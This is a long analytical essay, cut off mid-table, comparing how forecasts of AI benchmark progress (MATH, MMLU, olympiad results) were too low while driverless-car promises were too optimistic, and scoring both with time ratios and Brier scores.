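| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The two language results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence ranges, and the other two fell inside. If the ranges had been sound, each result would have had a one in ten chance of falling outside. The chance of at least two misses would then be about 5 percent if the four results were independent. MATH and MMLU are not quite independent, because a better language model improves both scores, so the true chance is somewhat higher, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation.

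Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety.

The size of the MATH error depends on when one paper came out. According to Ajeya, Google published its Minerva model on 29 June 2022, the day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7 percent, although Google's paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20 percent. If Google had waited two more days, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high for 2022, and the error would have appeared a year later, because the forecasters expected only 21 percent in 2023. Their forecast for 2025 is a more useful comparison, because they expected 52 percent and AI came within two points of that three years early.

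Google built Minerva by training a large language model further on mathematical and scientific text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, and Google sampled many answers to each problem and kept the most common one. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the MATH benchmark in early 2021, had noted that bigger models scored only slightly better and said that "we will need algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". Progress did require new methods, but they arrived in less than a year and a half.

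Poor forecasters or poor incentives could also explain the miss, as could Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a range entrants could give. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using a tool with no such limit. Samotsvety thought there was only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50 percent. Lifland said the limit had not affected his own MATH forecast, which he called "quite poor", but he thought it might have mattered for MMLU. The limit may therefore explain part of the smaller error, on MMLU, but it does not explain the larger one, on MATH.

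Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, because the forecasters had been more optimistic about progress than he was, and he considered himself more optimistic than his colleagues. No researchers had registered predictions, so nobody could test this.

### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons, and graded them a year later in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). By then, the best MATH score was 69.6 percent, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics. GPT-4 itself scored 86.4 percent on MMLU.

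Steinhardt's forecasts were close. He had given a 41 percent chance that the MATH score would be lower than it turned out to be, and a 66 percent chance for MMLU, so he slightly overestimated the first and slightly underestimated the second. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did a little better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. Their middle estimate in July 2022 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the methods of two existing models should already give about 74 percent.

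For MATH, he listed the possible sources of improvement and estimated how many points each could add. He thought that better ways of combining many answers might add 8 points, more mathematical training data about 5, and better step-by-step reasoning 3 to 5. Since not all of these would happen, he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, which would have brought the score to about 64 percent. The actual gain was about 19 points, and OpenAI reached 69.6 percent. He had also looked at the overall trend, and his final estimate was higher than OpenAI's result. He had forgotten that companies would train larger models on more data, and that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respects. OpenAI had in fact used much less specialised mathematical text than Google.

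Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament, the superforecasters in that tournament, and Hypermind. The ranking has clear weaknesses, since he was judging himself on two questions and had to estimate how the tournament's 2024 forecasts would turn out, because it had asked only about 2024 and 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters still underestimated progress, but it cites Steinhardt's post for this and so adds no independent evidence.

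The contest's 2021 forecast of 52 percent on MATH in 2025 was also far too low. By 2025 the best models scored more than 97 percent on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark.

### The 2022 tournament

The separate tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that helped others forecast better.

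Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students.

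| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result is the easiest to interpret because an AI system either reaches the gold-medal standard by a given date or does not. The superforecasters put the odds at more than 40 to 1 against it. The experts thought it nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but still very unlikely.

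Some of the superforecasters began with out-of-date information. In the first stage, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55 percent, although Minerva had already reached 50.3 percent. Steinhardt thinks they had not taken Minerva's result into account. They raised their forecasts after the discussions, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the final forecasts were still too low.

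The superforecasters' difficulty was specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they were almost exactly as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions. On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and predicted too much progress. The superforecasters' median estimate was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Building carbon-capture plants, like putting self-driving taxis on the streets, takes physical equipment and money.

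The institute also compared people with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These results support both rules in general, but provide little evidence about AI in particular. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. MATH scores, however, rose quickly. A no-change forecast in the summer of 2022 would have kept the score at 50.3 percent, but a year later the actual score was 19 points higher.

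The researchers Katja Grace surveyed in mid-2022 also underestimated progress on practical tasks. They expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay or answer simple factual questions better than an expert. According to Ajeya Cotra, ChatGPT and then GPT-4 could do both within months. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had believed that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and said in 2023 that the pace of progress had caught him "completely" off guard.

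### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By 2025 some forecasters were doing much better. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, helped analyse the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
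|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Research engineering in machine learning (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch concluded that the forecasts were mostly close, except for Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3 percent. That score later rose to 72.6 percent, so that forecast was also more than 12 points too low.

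Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of including the result. These ranges were much better than those of 2021. On the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges included the result, and the average was 81 percent, so the respondents as a group were about as uncertain about benchmarks as they should have been.

AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their good predictions don't show that experts in general have learned to forecast AI progress, because the sample consisted largely of people who already expected fast progress.

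Even this group underestimated the revenue of three leading AI developers. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Only 58 percent of the respondents' 80 percent confidence ranges included the actual figure, the lowest share for any question.

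Other forecasters have continued to make forecasts that were too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and the public. In 2026 the panel's median forecast for one hard coding test was 14 percent, and an AI system has since scored 33 percent. This is only one question, but the forecast was too low, as in 2021 and 2022, and the panel is much closer to mainstream expert opinion than AI Digest's readers are.

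### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts of progress in language models were too fast. The best known is from AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research by 2027, and their systems then improve very quickly. The group later compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It has since raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

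At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, eight months of predicted progress takes about a year. This is a real error, but a much smaller one than Tesla's promise of a million robotaxis. The percentages are rough because they come from a self-assessment that combined many different measures into a single figure.

Lifland, a co-author, had thought in 2021 that the Hypermind crowd expected too much of language models. He predicted too little progress that year and too much four years later. He seems to have overcorrected for the first error, though two forecasts are not enough to be sure.

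Some forecasts by AI Digest's readers were also too high. They expected 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew that companies trained their models with this benchmark in mind, but the score stopped near 81 percent. This puzzled Epoch's analyst, who doubted that faulty questions were the reason. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 makes faulty questions a more plausible explanation. It found that at least 59 percent of the 138 problems it checked, about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Forecasters may have judged the models' abilities correctly but overestimated the scores that were possible on this benchmark.

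Respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They expected 2 percent, and the figure was about 0.6 percent.

### Why the forecasts were too low

In the summer of 2021, researchers had published MATH results for only a couple of language models, too few to show a reliable trend. With so little information, forecasters should have given a wide range, but they thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely. They could have looked at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7 to 49 percent within about a year of the test's publication. Minerva's jump on MATH, from 7 to 50 percent, was almost the same size.

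A single new result can also lead forecasters to expect too much. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while AI Digest was collecting forecasts, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2 percent to about 25. After the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 rose from well below the eventual result to somewhat above it. Epoch's analyst had expected a score above 50 percent and thought 75 would not be unreasonable. He now thinks he gave the jump too much weight.

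Many forecasters also distrusted steep trends. In the 2022 tournament, both groups expected the most expensive AI training run to cost about $100 million to $180 million in 2030. The institute acknowledged within a year that the groups' forecast for 2024 was already wrong. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the groups expected spending to grow by about 6 to 20 percent a year, while Epoch's estimate was 34 to 91 percent. Spending would double every four to twelve years at the tournament's rates and every one to two and a half years at Epoch's.

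Some participants argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Others argued that companies were cutting costs, that cheaper chips and better methods would offset the growth of models, or that developers would run out of data. The experts were better informed than the superforecasters and started with much higher estimates. Together, these plausible arguments persuaded the experts to lower their estimates during the discussions, which made the estimates less accurate. The superforecasters raised theirs a little.

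The years before 2021 had also given forecasters reason to be cautious about steep trends. Driverless cars had just missed their deadlines, and a July 2021 review of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, mentioned by Open Philanthropy (2023), had found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Steinhardt's contest opened a month later, and its forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

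Some people also expected a hard test to remain out of reach for a long time. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because models were so far from being able to solve the problems. Steinhardt had worried about this himself. But how hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how long a program will need to learn it. The computer science students who scored between 40 and 90 percent had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who went through the problems in 2023, argued in reply to Ajeya that many or even most of them only required putting numbers into a standard method. If he is right, the test was easier than its reputation, and the low scores of 2021 were due more to the limits of the models at the time than to the difficulty of the mathematics.

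In a more recent example, several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). A year earlier, the systems that reached the gold-medal standard had all failed to solve the sixth problem, usually the hardest, and it would have been easy to conclude that solving it took a mathematical creativity that AI lacked.

Outsiders also know less than the companies do. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament wrote, in a reply to Steinhardt, that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI published it. The other entrants could not have known the score, but they could have allowed for published scores lagging behind the best unpublished ones. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made a related mistake about Cybench, a hacking test. Several thought that companies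 would avoid publishing high scores because those scores might attract scrutiny from regulators, but the companies published them.

The same participant suspected that Hypermind's display of the current best score had pulled less informed entrants towards it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, suggested that superforecasters deferred to each other too much. He reasoned that people who enter many tournaments learn that agreeing with superforecasters usually works well. No one has properly tested either claim, but deference would explain why a group's median forecast could be far off even when its members had good individual records.

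These conditions return each time researchers replace a benchmark. Once models score above 90 percent on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, so researchers write a harder one, often from questions that current models get wrong. This is why the best score on FrontierMath was 2 percent at its release. Its forecasters, like those who predicted scores on MATH in 2021, had a very low starting score, almost no history and problems that looked impossible.

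## Scoring the two kinds of error on one scale

Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and they still haven't arrived. The MATH forecasters expected a score of 12.7 percent in 2022, and the best model got 50.3. The first error is measured in years and the second in percentage points, so comparing their sizes requires a common unit. Both can be measured in time, because a forecast of a rising score also implies a date for reaching each score. Probability can also be the common unit for any yes-or-no question.

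The calculations that follow are illustrations. The dates and outcomes are real, but nobody stated most of the probabilities.

### The time ratio

The time ratio is the actual wait for an event divided by the forecast wait:

time ratio = actual wait / forecast wait

A ratio of 1 means the event came exactly on time. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too optimistic, and a ratio below 1 means it was too cautious.

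Musk made his promise on 22 April 2019, 1.7 years before the end of 2020, the latest deadline his words allow. By early December 2026 the wait had lasted 7.6 years, so the ratio is 7.6 / 1.7, or about 4.5. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes his fuller sentence, in which he mentioned a year, then a year and three months, before settling on "next year for sure". The ratio is 6.1 if the deadline was a year and three months.

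The ratio is still rising. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 1,507 Tesla vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas in mid-November, and notes that a registered car may not be carrying anyone. Tesla plans a factory building near Berlin that could make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. If that plan works and Tesla has its million robotaxis by the end of 2030, the final ratio will be 6.9.

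IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars* quotes Zimmer's five-year forecast that driverless cars would "provide the majority of Lyft rides across the country". His essay appeared on 18 September 2016, and 10.2 years had passed by December 2026, so the ratio of elapsed time to forecast time is a little over 2.

Driverless cars provide nowhere near a majority of Lyft's rides. Lyft gave 273.5 million rides in the third quarter of 2026 (Kollmann, 2026, *Lyft Stock Hits the Brakes After Q3 Earnings*). Waymo's half a million paid rides a week come to about 6.5 million a quarter. Even if all of them had been booked through Lyft, driverless cars would have provided about 2 percent of its rides. Lyft's finance chief expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to scale (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*).

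The MATH forecast needs one extra step, which turns a score into a date:

1. In August 2021 the forecasters expected 31 percent in June 2024 and 52 percent in June 2025.
2. On a straight line between those two points, their forecast reaches 50.3 percent around the end of May 2025, which is 45.5 months after mid-August 2021.
3. Minerva reached 50.3 percent on 29 June 2022, after 10.5 months.
4. The time ratio is 10.5 / 45.5, or about 0.23.

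Progress therefore took a little under a quarter of the time the forecasters expected.

Brooks's forecast about taxis that let riders choose their pick-up point was also too cautious. He wrote on 1 January 2018 that no such service would exist before 2032, 14 years later. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in mid-2024, after about 6.5 years, so the ratio is 0.46 if Waymo's service counts. Brooks still says it does not, because three separate crews of people help the cars. His forecast for the first, more limited driverless taxi service was much more accurate. He gave the date as 2022 in his original post and 2021 in his later tables. Cruise began charging in June 2022, so the ratio is 1.1 for the original date and 1.5 for the later one.

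| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million Tesla robotaxis | 1.7 years | 7.6 years so far | Above 4.5 |
| Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 5 years | 10.2 years so far | Above 2.0 |
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city (Brooks) | 4 years, or 3 by his later tables | 4.4 years | 1.1 or 1.5 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point (Brooks) | 14 years | 6.5 years | 0.46 |
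| 50.3 percent on MATH | 3.8 years | 0.9 years | 0.23 |

### Unresolved forecasts, medians and logarithms

A forecast that hasn't come true yet gives only a lower bound on its ratio. Tesla's is at least 4.5. In 2019 Urmson, who then ran the driverless-vehicle company Aurora, said that driverless cars would be slowly integrated onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years", as Brooks quotes him. He didn't name a precise event, but if he had, his ratio so far would be about 0.25, because only seven and a half of the thirty years have passed. That looks like the MATH error, but it is too early to tell whether his forecast was wrong.

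Other ratios will never reach a final value. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, so the fleets it promised for 2019 are not coming. The ratio for that prediction is 4.3 today and will keep rising.

This makes the mean a bad summary. The mean of the five ratios in the table is at least 1.7. If the Tesla and Lyft forecasts both came true at the end of 2030, it would be between 2.3 and 2.4, depending on which of Brooks's dates is used. If one of them never came true, the mean would have no final value. The median is the ratio for Brooks's first taxi service (1.1 or 1.5) in all these cases, because it depends only on how many ratios lie on each side of it, and the two unresolved ones are already above it. The median is exact when it falls on a resolved forecast, but if most forecasts are unresolved, it is also a lower bound.

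Even if every forecast had resolved, the mean would still exaggerate optimism, because ratios for cautious errors fall between 0 and 1, while ratios for optimistic errors can grow without limit. Suppose one event takes twice as long as forecast and another takes half as long. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, so the forecaster appears too optimistic by a quarter although the two errors are equally large.

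The base-2 logarithm of a ratio puts both kinds of error on one scale by counting doublings. "Twice as long" becomes +1 and "half as long" becomes −1, so the two cancel when added.

| Forecast | Time ratio | Doublings (log base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis | 4.5 | +2.2 |
| Lyft rides | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| First driverless taxi service | 1.1 or 1.5 | +0.1 or +0.6 |
| Free choice of pick-up point | 0.46 | −1.1 |
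| MATH | 0.23 | −2.1 |

On this scale, Musk's forecast and the MATH forecast are errors of almost the same size in opposite directions. Most people would probably call Musk's much worse, with some reason, since he was selling cars and forecasting less than two years ahead. But people who planned around a MATH score of 50 percent in 2025 were, proportionally, about as wrong about the timing as people who planned around robotaxis in 2020 were by the end of 2026. Unlike the MATH error, Musk's is still growing.

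The five logarithms largely cancel out, summing to 0.1 or 0.6 depending on Brooks's date. This sum is not evidence about forecasters in general, because the five forecasts were hand-picked and a different selection could give a very different sum.

The time ratio also requires a forecast arrival date, which a no-change forecaster doesn't give. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates pose a milder version of this problem, because they would be equally right at a ratio of 1.1 or 10. To score these forecasters, one has to ask them a yes or no question and record how sure they are.

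### The Brier score

The Brier score does this. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each event, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 1 for one who is always certain and wrong. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, because the error is 0.5 either way and 0.5² is 0.25. That makes 0.25 a useful score to beat, since always saying 50 percent takes no knowledge.

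Of seven events, three happened and four did not. A no-change forecaster gives each event a 10 percent probability, and a believer gives each 90 percent. The 90 percent figure seems to fairly reflect the confidence of the promises. Musk, for example, told investors he felt "very confident" about 2020, CBS News reported.

| Event | Year asked | Happened? | Penalty for saying 10% | Penalty for saying 90% |
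|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large GM robotaxi fleets in several dense cities by the end of 2019 | 2017 | No | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| A million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020 | 2019 | No | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Watson works out the causes of 80 percent of cancers by the end of 2017 | 2017 | No | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Fewer radiologists in the United States in 2021 than in 2016 | 2016 | No | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| A MATH score above 55 percent by the end of 2024 | 2022 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.01 |
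| A gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2022 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point in a major US city before 2032 | 2018 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.353 | 0.467 |

The no-change forecaster's penalties total 4 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.47, an average of 0.353 over the seven forecasts. The believer's total 4 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.01 = 3.27, an average of 0.467. The no-change forecaster does better than the believer, but both do worse than someone who said 50 percent each time, whose average would be 0.25.

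Ten percent is not an unfairly low probability to assign to the no-change forecaster. In 2022, superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance, for a penalty of 0.95, and experts gave it 8.6 percent, for a penalty of 0.84.

A second list has ten events: eight driverless-car promises that failed outright by their own deadlines, and two successes, the MATH score and the olympiad medal. The no-change forecaster's penalties are 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.70, so her score is 0.17. She now comfortably beats the 50 percent forecaster, while the believer's score worsens to 0.65. Her score improved only because the share of successes fell from three in seven on the first list to two in ten on the second.

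### The 30 percent break-even

A little algebra shows where the line falls. Let s be the share of listed events that happen. A forecaster who always says 10 percent pays 0.81 for each event that happens and 0.01 for each that doesn't, so her score is:

0.81s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.01 + 0.8s

The forecaster who says 10 percent scores 0.01 + 0.8s, where s is the share of listed events that happen. She beats the 50 percent forecaster, who scores 0.25, only if s is below 30 percent. The share is 43 percent in the seven-event list, so she does worse there, and 20 percent in the ten-event list, so she does better.

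By the same algebra, the break-even rate for any two probabilities is halfway between them. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, it is 30%. A no-change forecaster who says 10% beats a believer who says 90% whenever fewer than half of the events happen.

Under this rule, a forecaster also gains little from extreme confidence. Brooks recounts that in 2019 the investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat the robotaxis if Tesla had a million of them on the road in 2020. That sounds like a probability of 1 percent or less. Saying 1 percent instead of 10 lowers the penalty by about 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and raises it by 0.17 if it does. The break-even rate is halfway between the two forecasts, so 1 percent scores better on average only if fewer than about one such event in eighteen happens. Lee was right about Tesla, but anybody who gave every bold claim about AI such a low probability would have received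 a large penalty for the olympiad.

With so few events, one disputed outcome can change whether a forecaster beats the 50 percent forecaster. Suppose Brooks is right that Waymo's service is not really driverless because of what its remote staff do, and suppose nothing better arrives before 2032. Then only two of the seven events happen, or 29 percent, and the no-change forecaster's score falls from 0.353 to 0.239. She then narrowly beats the 50 percent forecaster instead of losing to him.

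### Scoring a trend forecast on the same events

A trend forecaster needs a series of past figures to extend, and two of the seven events had none. Nobody had a yearly count of the causes of cancer that Watson had identified, and in 2022 there was no series of AI results at the olympiad. For the other five events, we can assume she gives a probability of 90 percent if the trend reaches the target by the deadline and 10 percent if it doesn't.

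Three of the five are straightforward. The number of American radiologists had been growing before 2016, which suggested there would be more of them in 2021, so she says 10 percent. The best MATH score had risen from 6.9 to 50.3 percent in under a year and at that pace would pass 55 percent within weeks, so she says 90 percent.

For Tesla's robotaxis she can use Waymo's mileage, since Waymo was the leader. Its cars drove about six million miles in 2018, according to Waymo (2019). A million robotaxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover 50 billion miles, more than 8,000 times as many. *Autonomous vehicle timeline* (2025) reports that Waymo's mileage roughly tripled each year between 2014 and 2019. Even at that rate, an eight-thousandfold increase would take a little over eight years, until about 2027. She puts the chance for 2020 at 10 percent, and she is right.

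Her forecasts for the other two events, GM's fleets and the taxis that let riders choose their pick-up point, depend on which trend she extends. If she counts paid rides with nobody at the wheel, the total is zero throughout 2017 and 2018, so she forecasts zero, as the no-change forecaster does. She is then right about GM and wrong about the taxis.

She could instead extrapolate from a measure of how well the cars drove. The obvious one at the time was the disengagement rate, which companies testing in California had to report every year. A disengagement happens when the test driver takes over from the software or the software hands control back. Waymo (2017) reported that its rate had fallen in a year from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles, so the average distance between disengagements rose from 1,250 miles to 5,000.

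A forecaster in 2017 could have used the human crash rate as the target. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives that rate as 4.7 per million miles, or one crash every 213,000 miles. To reach it from 5,000 miles, the cars had to improve about 43-fold. If they improved fourfold each year, that would take 2.7 years, so the forecaster would have expected them to match human drivers in the autumn of 2019, the year for which GM promised its fleets.

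The trouble is what happens when she repeats the exercise with each new report. The table extends only the latest year's change.

| Latest figures | Miles between Waymo's disengagements | When the cars would match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | 1,250 to 5,000 | Autumn 2019 |
| 2016 to 2017 | 5,000 to 5,595 | Around 2050 |
| 2017 to 2018 | 5,595 to 11,017 | Spring 2023 |
| 2020 to 2021 | 29,945 to about 7,900 | Never |

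*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives the 2020 figure and notes that it was Waymo's sixth yearly improvement in a row. The 2021 figure comes from a news article republished by techyes, in which Waymo blamed the drop on introducing a new vehicle. Using the average improvement since 2015 gives steadier answers of late 2022 from the 2017 figures and early 2023 from the 2018 figures. Cruise began charging for rides in San Francisco in June 2022, so this version was fairly accurate.

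It may have done well by luck, because the measure is poor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) says that the disengagement rate depends on how well the human driver supervises the car, which changes as the software improves. It adds that statistical models can extrapolate disengagements quite accurately, but such forecasts do not predict safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that drivers may come to trust the car more and take over less often. Companies that drive mostly on motorways will also tend to report lower rates than those that test in cities. Even so, the paper said that a disengagement rate in proportion to the human crash rate might be achievable "in the near future", although the best company's rate in 2019 was still 16 times higher.

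Waymo and Cruise themselves rejected the disengagement rate as a measure. In February 2019 Waymo wrote that a lower rate showed its cars "getting better". A year later it said that the metric did not provide relevant insights, according to Claims Journal (2020). Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134 percent, so Vogt wasn't making excuses for a bad year.

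The human benchmark is also uncertain. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) uses crashes reported to the police, which happen about once every 500,000 miles. With that figure, the 2017 trend reaches the human level in the spring of 2020, shortly after GM's target date.

The scores for the five events are as follows.

| Forecaster | GM fleets | Tesla robotaxis | Fewer radiologists | MATH above 55% | Free-choice taxis | Brier score |
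|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Trend in paid driverless rides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Trend in disengagements | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.17 |
| Trend in disengagements, unsure about GM | 50% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.06 |

All the trend forecasters in the table extend the same figures for the radiologists and MATH, so the names in the left column describe only how they forecast cars. The forecaster in the last row noticed that her two finishing lines fell on either side of GM's deadline and said 50 percent. This improves her Brier score, but we should be a little suspicious, because it is easier to notice this after the event.

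The trend and no-change forecasters are both right about Tesla and the radiologists, but the trend forecaster does better on MATH. On cars, the trend in paid rides gives the same answers as no change. The trend in disengagements corrects the no-change forecaster's mistake about Waymo but is too optimistic about GM. Without the MATH question, the no-change forecaster and the first two trend forecasters all score 0.21.

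## Why the average depends on which forecasts are counted

A forecaster who gives every bold claim about AI a 10 percent chance scores well on a list of mostly driverless-car promises and badly on a list with several language-model results. Her score therefore depends largely on who chooses the claims.

### How forecasts get onto the list

Journalists usually collect predictions after they have failed. Hagerty and Gizmodo wrote about driverless cars in 2020 and 2021 because the cars had not arrived. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls that in 2017 somebody now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and told him that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. The story is worth telling because the prediction failed, and any correct prediction the same person made that afternoon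 has not been repeated.

This filter can change a score a great deal. Suppose companies make 100 bold promises and keep 30 of them. Journalists later recall half of the broken promises but only a tenth of the kept ones, leaving a list of 35 failures and 3 successes. On the full set, a forecaster who gives every promise a 10 percent chance of being kept gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as if she had always said 50 percent. On the journalists' list she gets 0.07 and looks very accurate.

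The way benchmarks are chosen for forecasting contests favours the opposite error, forecasts that are too low. Test writers often keep only the questions that a current model gets wrong, so a new test can make models look weaker than they are. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the writer keeps only the 40 that the first model got wrong. The first model scores zero on those 40. If the second model's mistakes are independent of the first's, it scores about 60 percent, although it is no better. Real models share many weaknesses, so the gap is smaller in practice, but a forecaster who takes the starting score as a measure of ability will still tend to guess too low.

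Organisers also need questions with undisputed answers, which favours exams, the tasks language models are best at. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor describe this problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave it a 95 percent chance of coming true by 2040. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but lawyers spend much of their time on work with no single right answer, such as preparing a court filing. Automating that work would change the profession far more, but it is much harder to turn into a contest question.

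People also retell some results more than others. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, the crowd was nearly right about video recognition and too optimistic about robustness, but only the MATH result became famous.

### Who was speaking

Eleven of the fourteen promises about cars came from companies with vehicles or rides to sell, and IBM was selling Watson. Most of the forecasts that were too low came from contestants paid for accuracy or from researchers answering a survey.

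A company's announced date and a forecaster's middle estimate are different kinds of statement. Suppose an engineer sees a 10 percent chance that a car will be ready within two years and a 50 percent chance that it will be ready within six. The company announces the two-year date, which motivates staff and excites investors. Even if the engineer's judgement is perfect, the company will miss that date nine times in ten. Comparing such a date with Hypermind's middle estimate for MATH is therefore a better way to learn about marketing than about whether people expect too much of AI.

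To separate the speaker from the subject, one needs examples of all four combinations.

| | Driving | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020. The wait so far is more than 4.5 times the forecast | Amodei, 2025: AI writing 90 percent of code within six months. The wait was more than twice the forecast |
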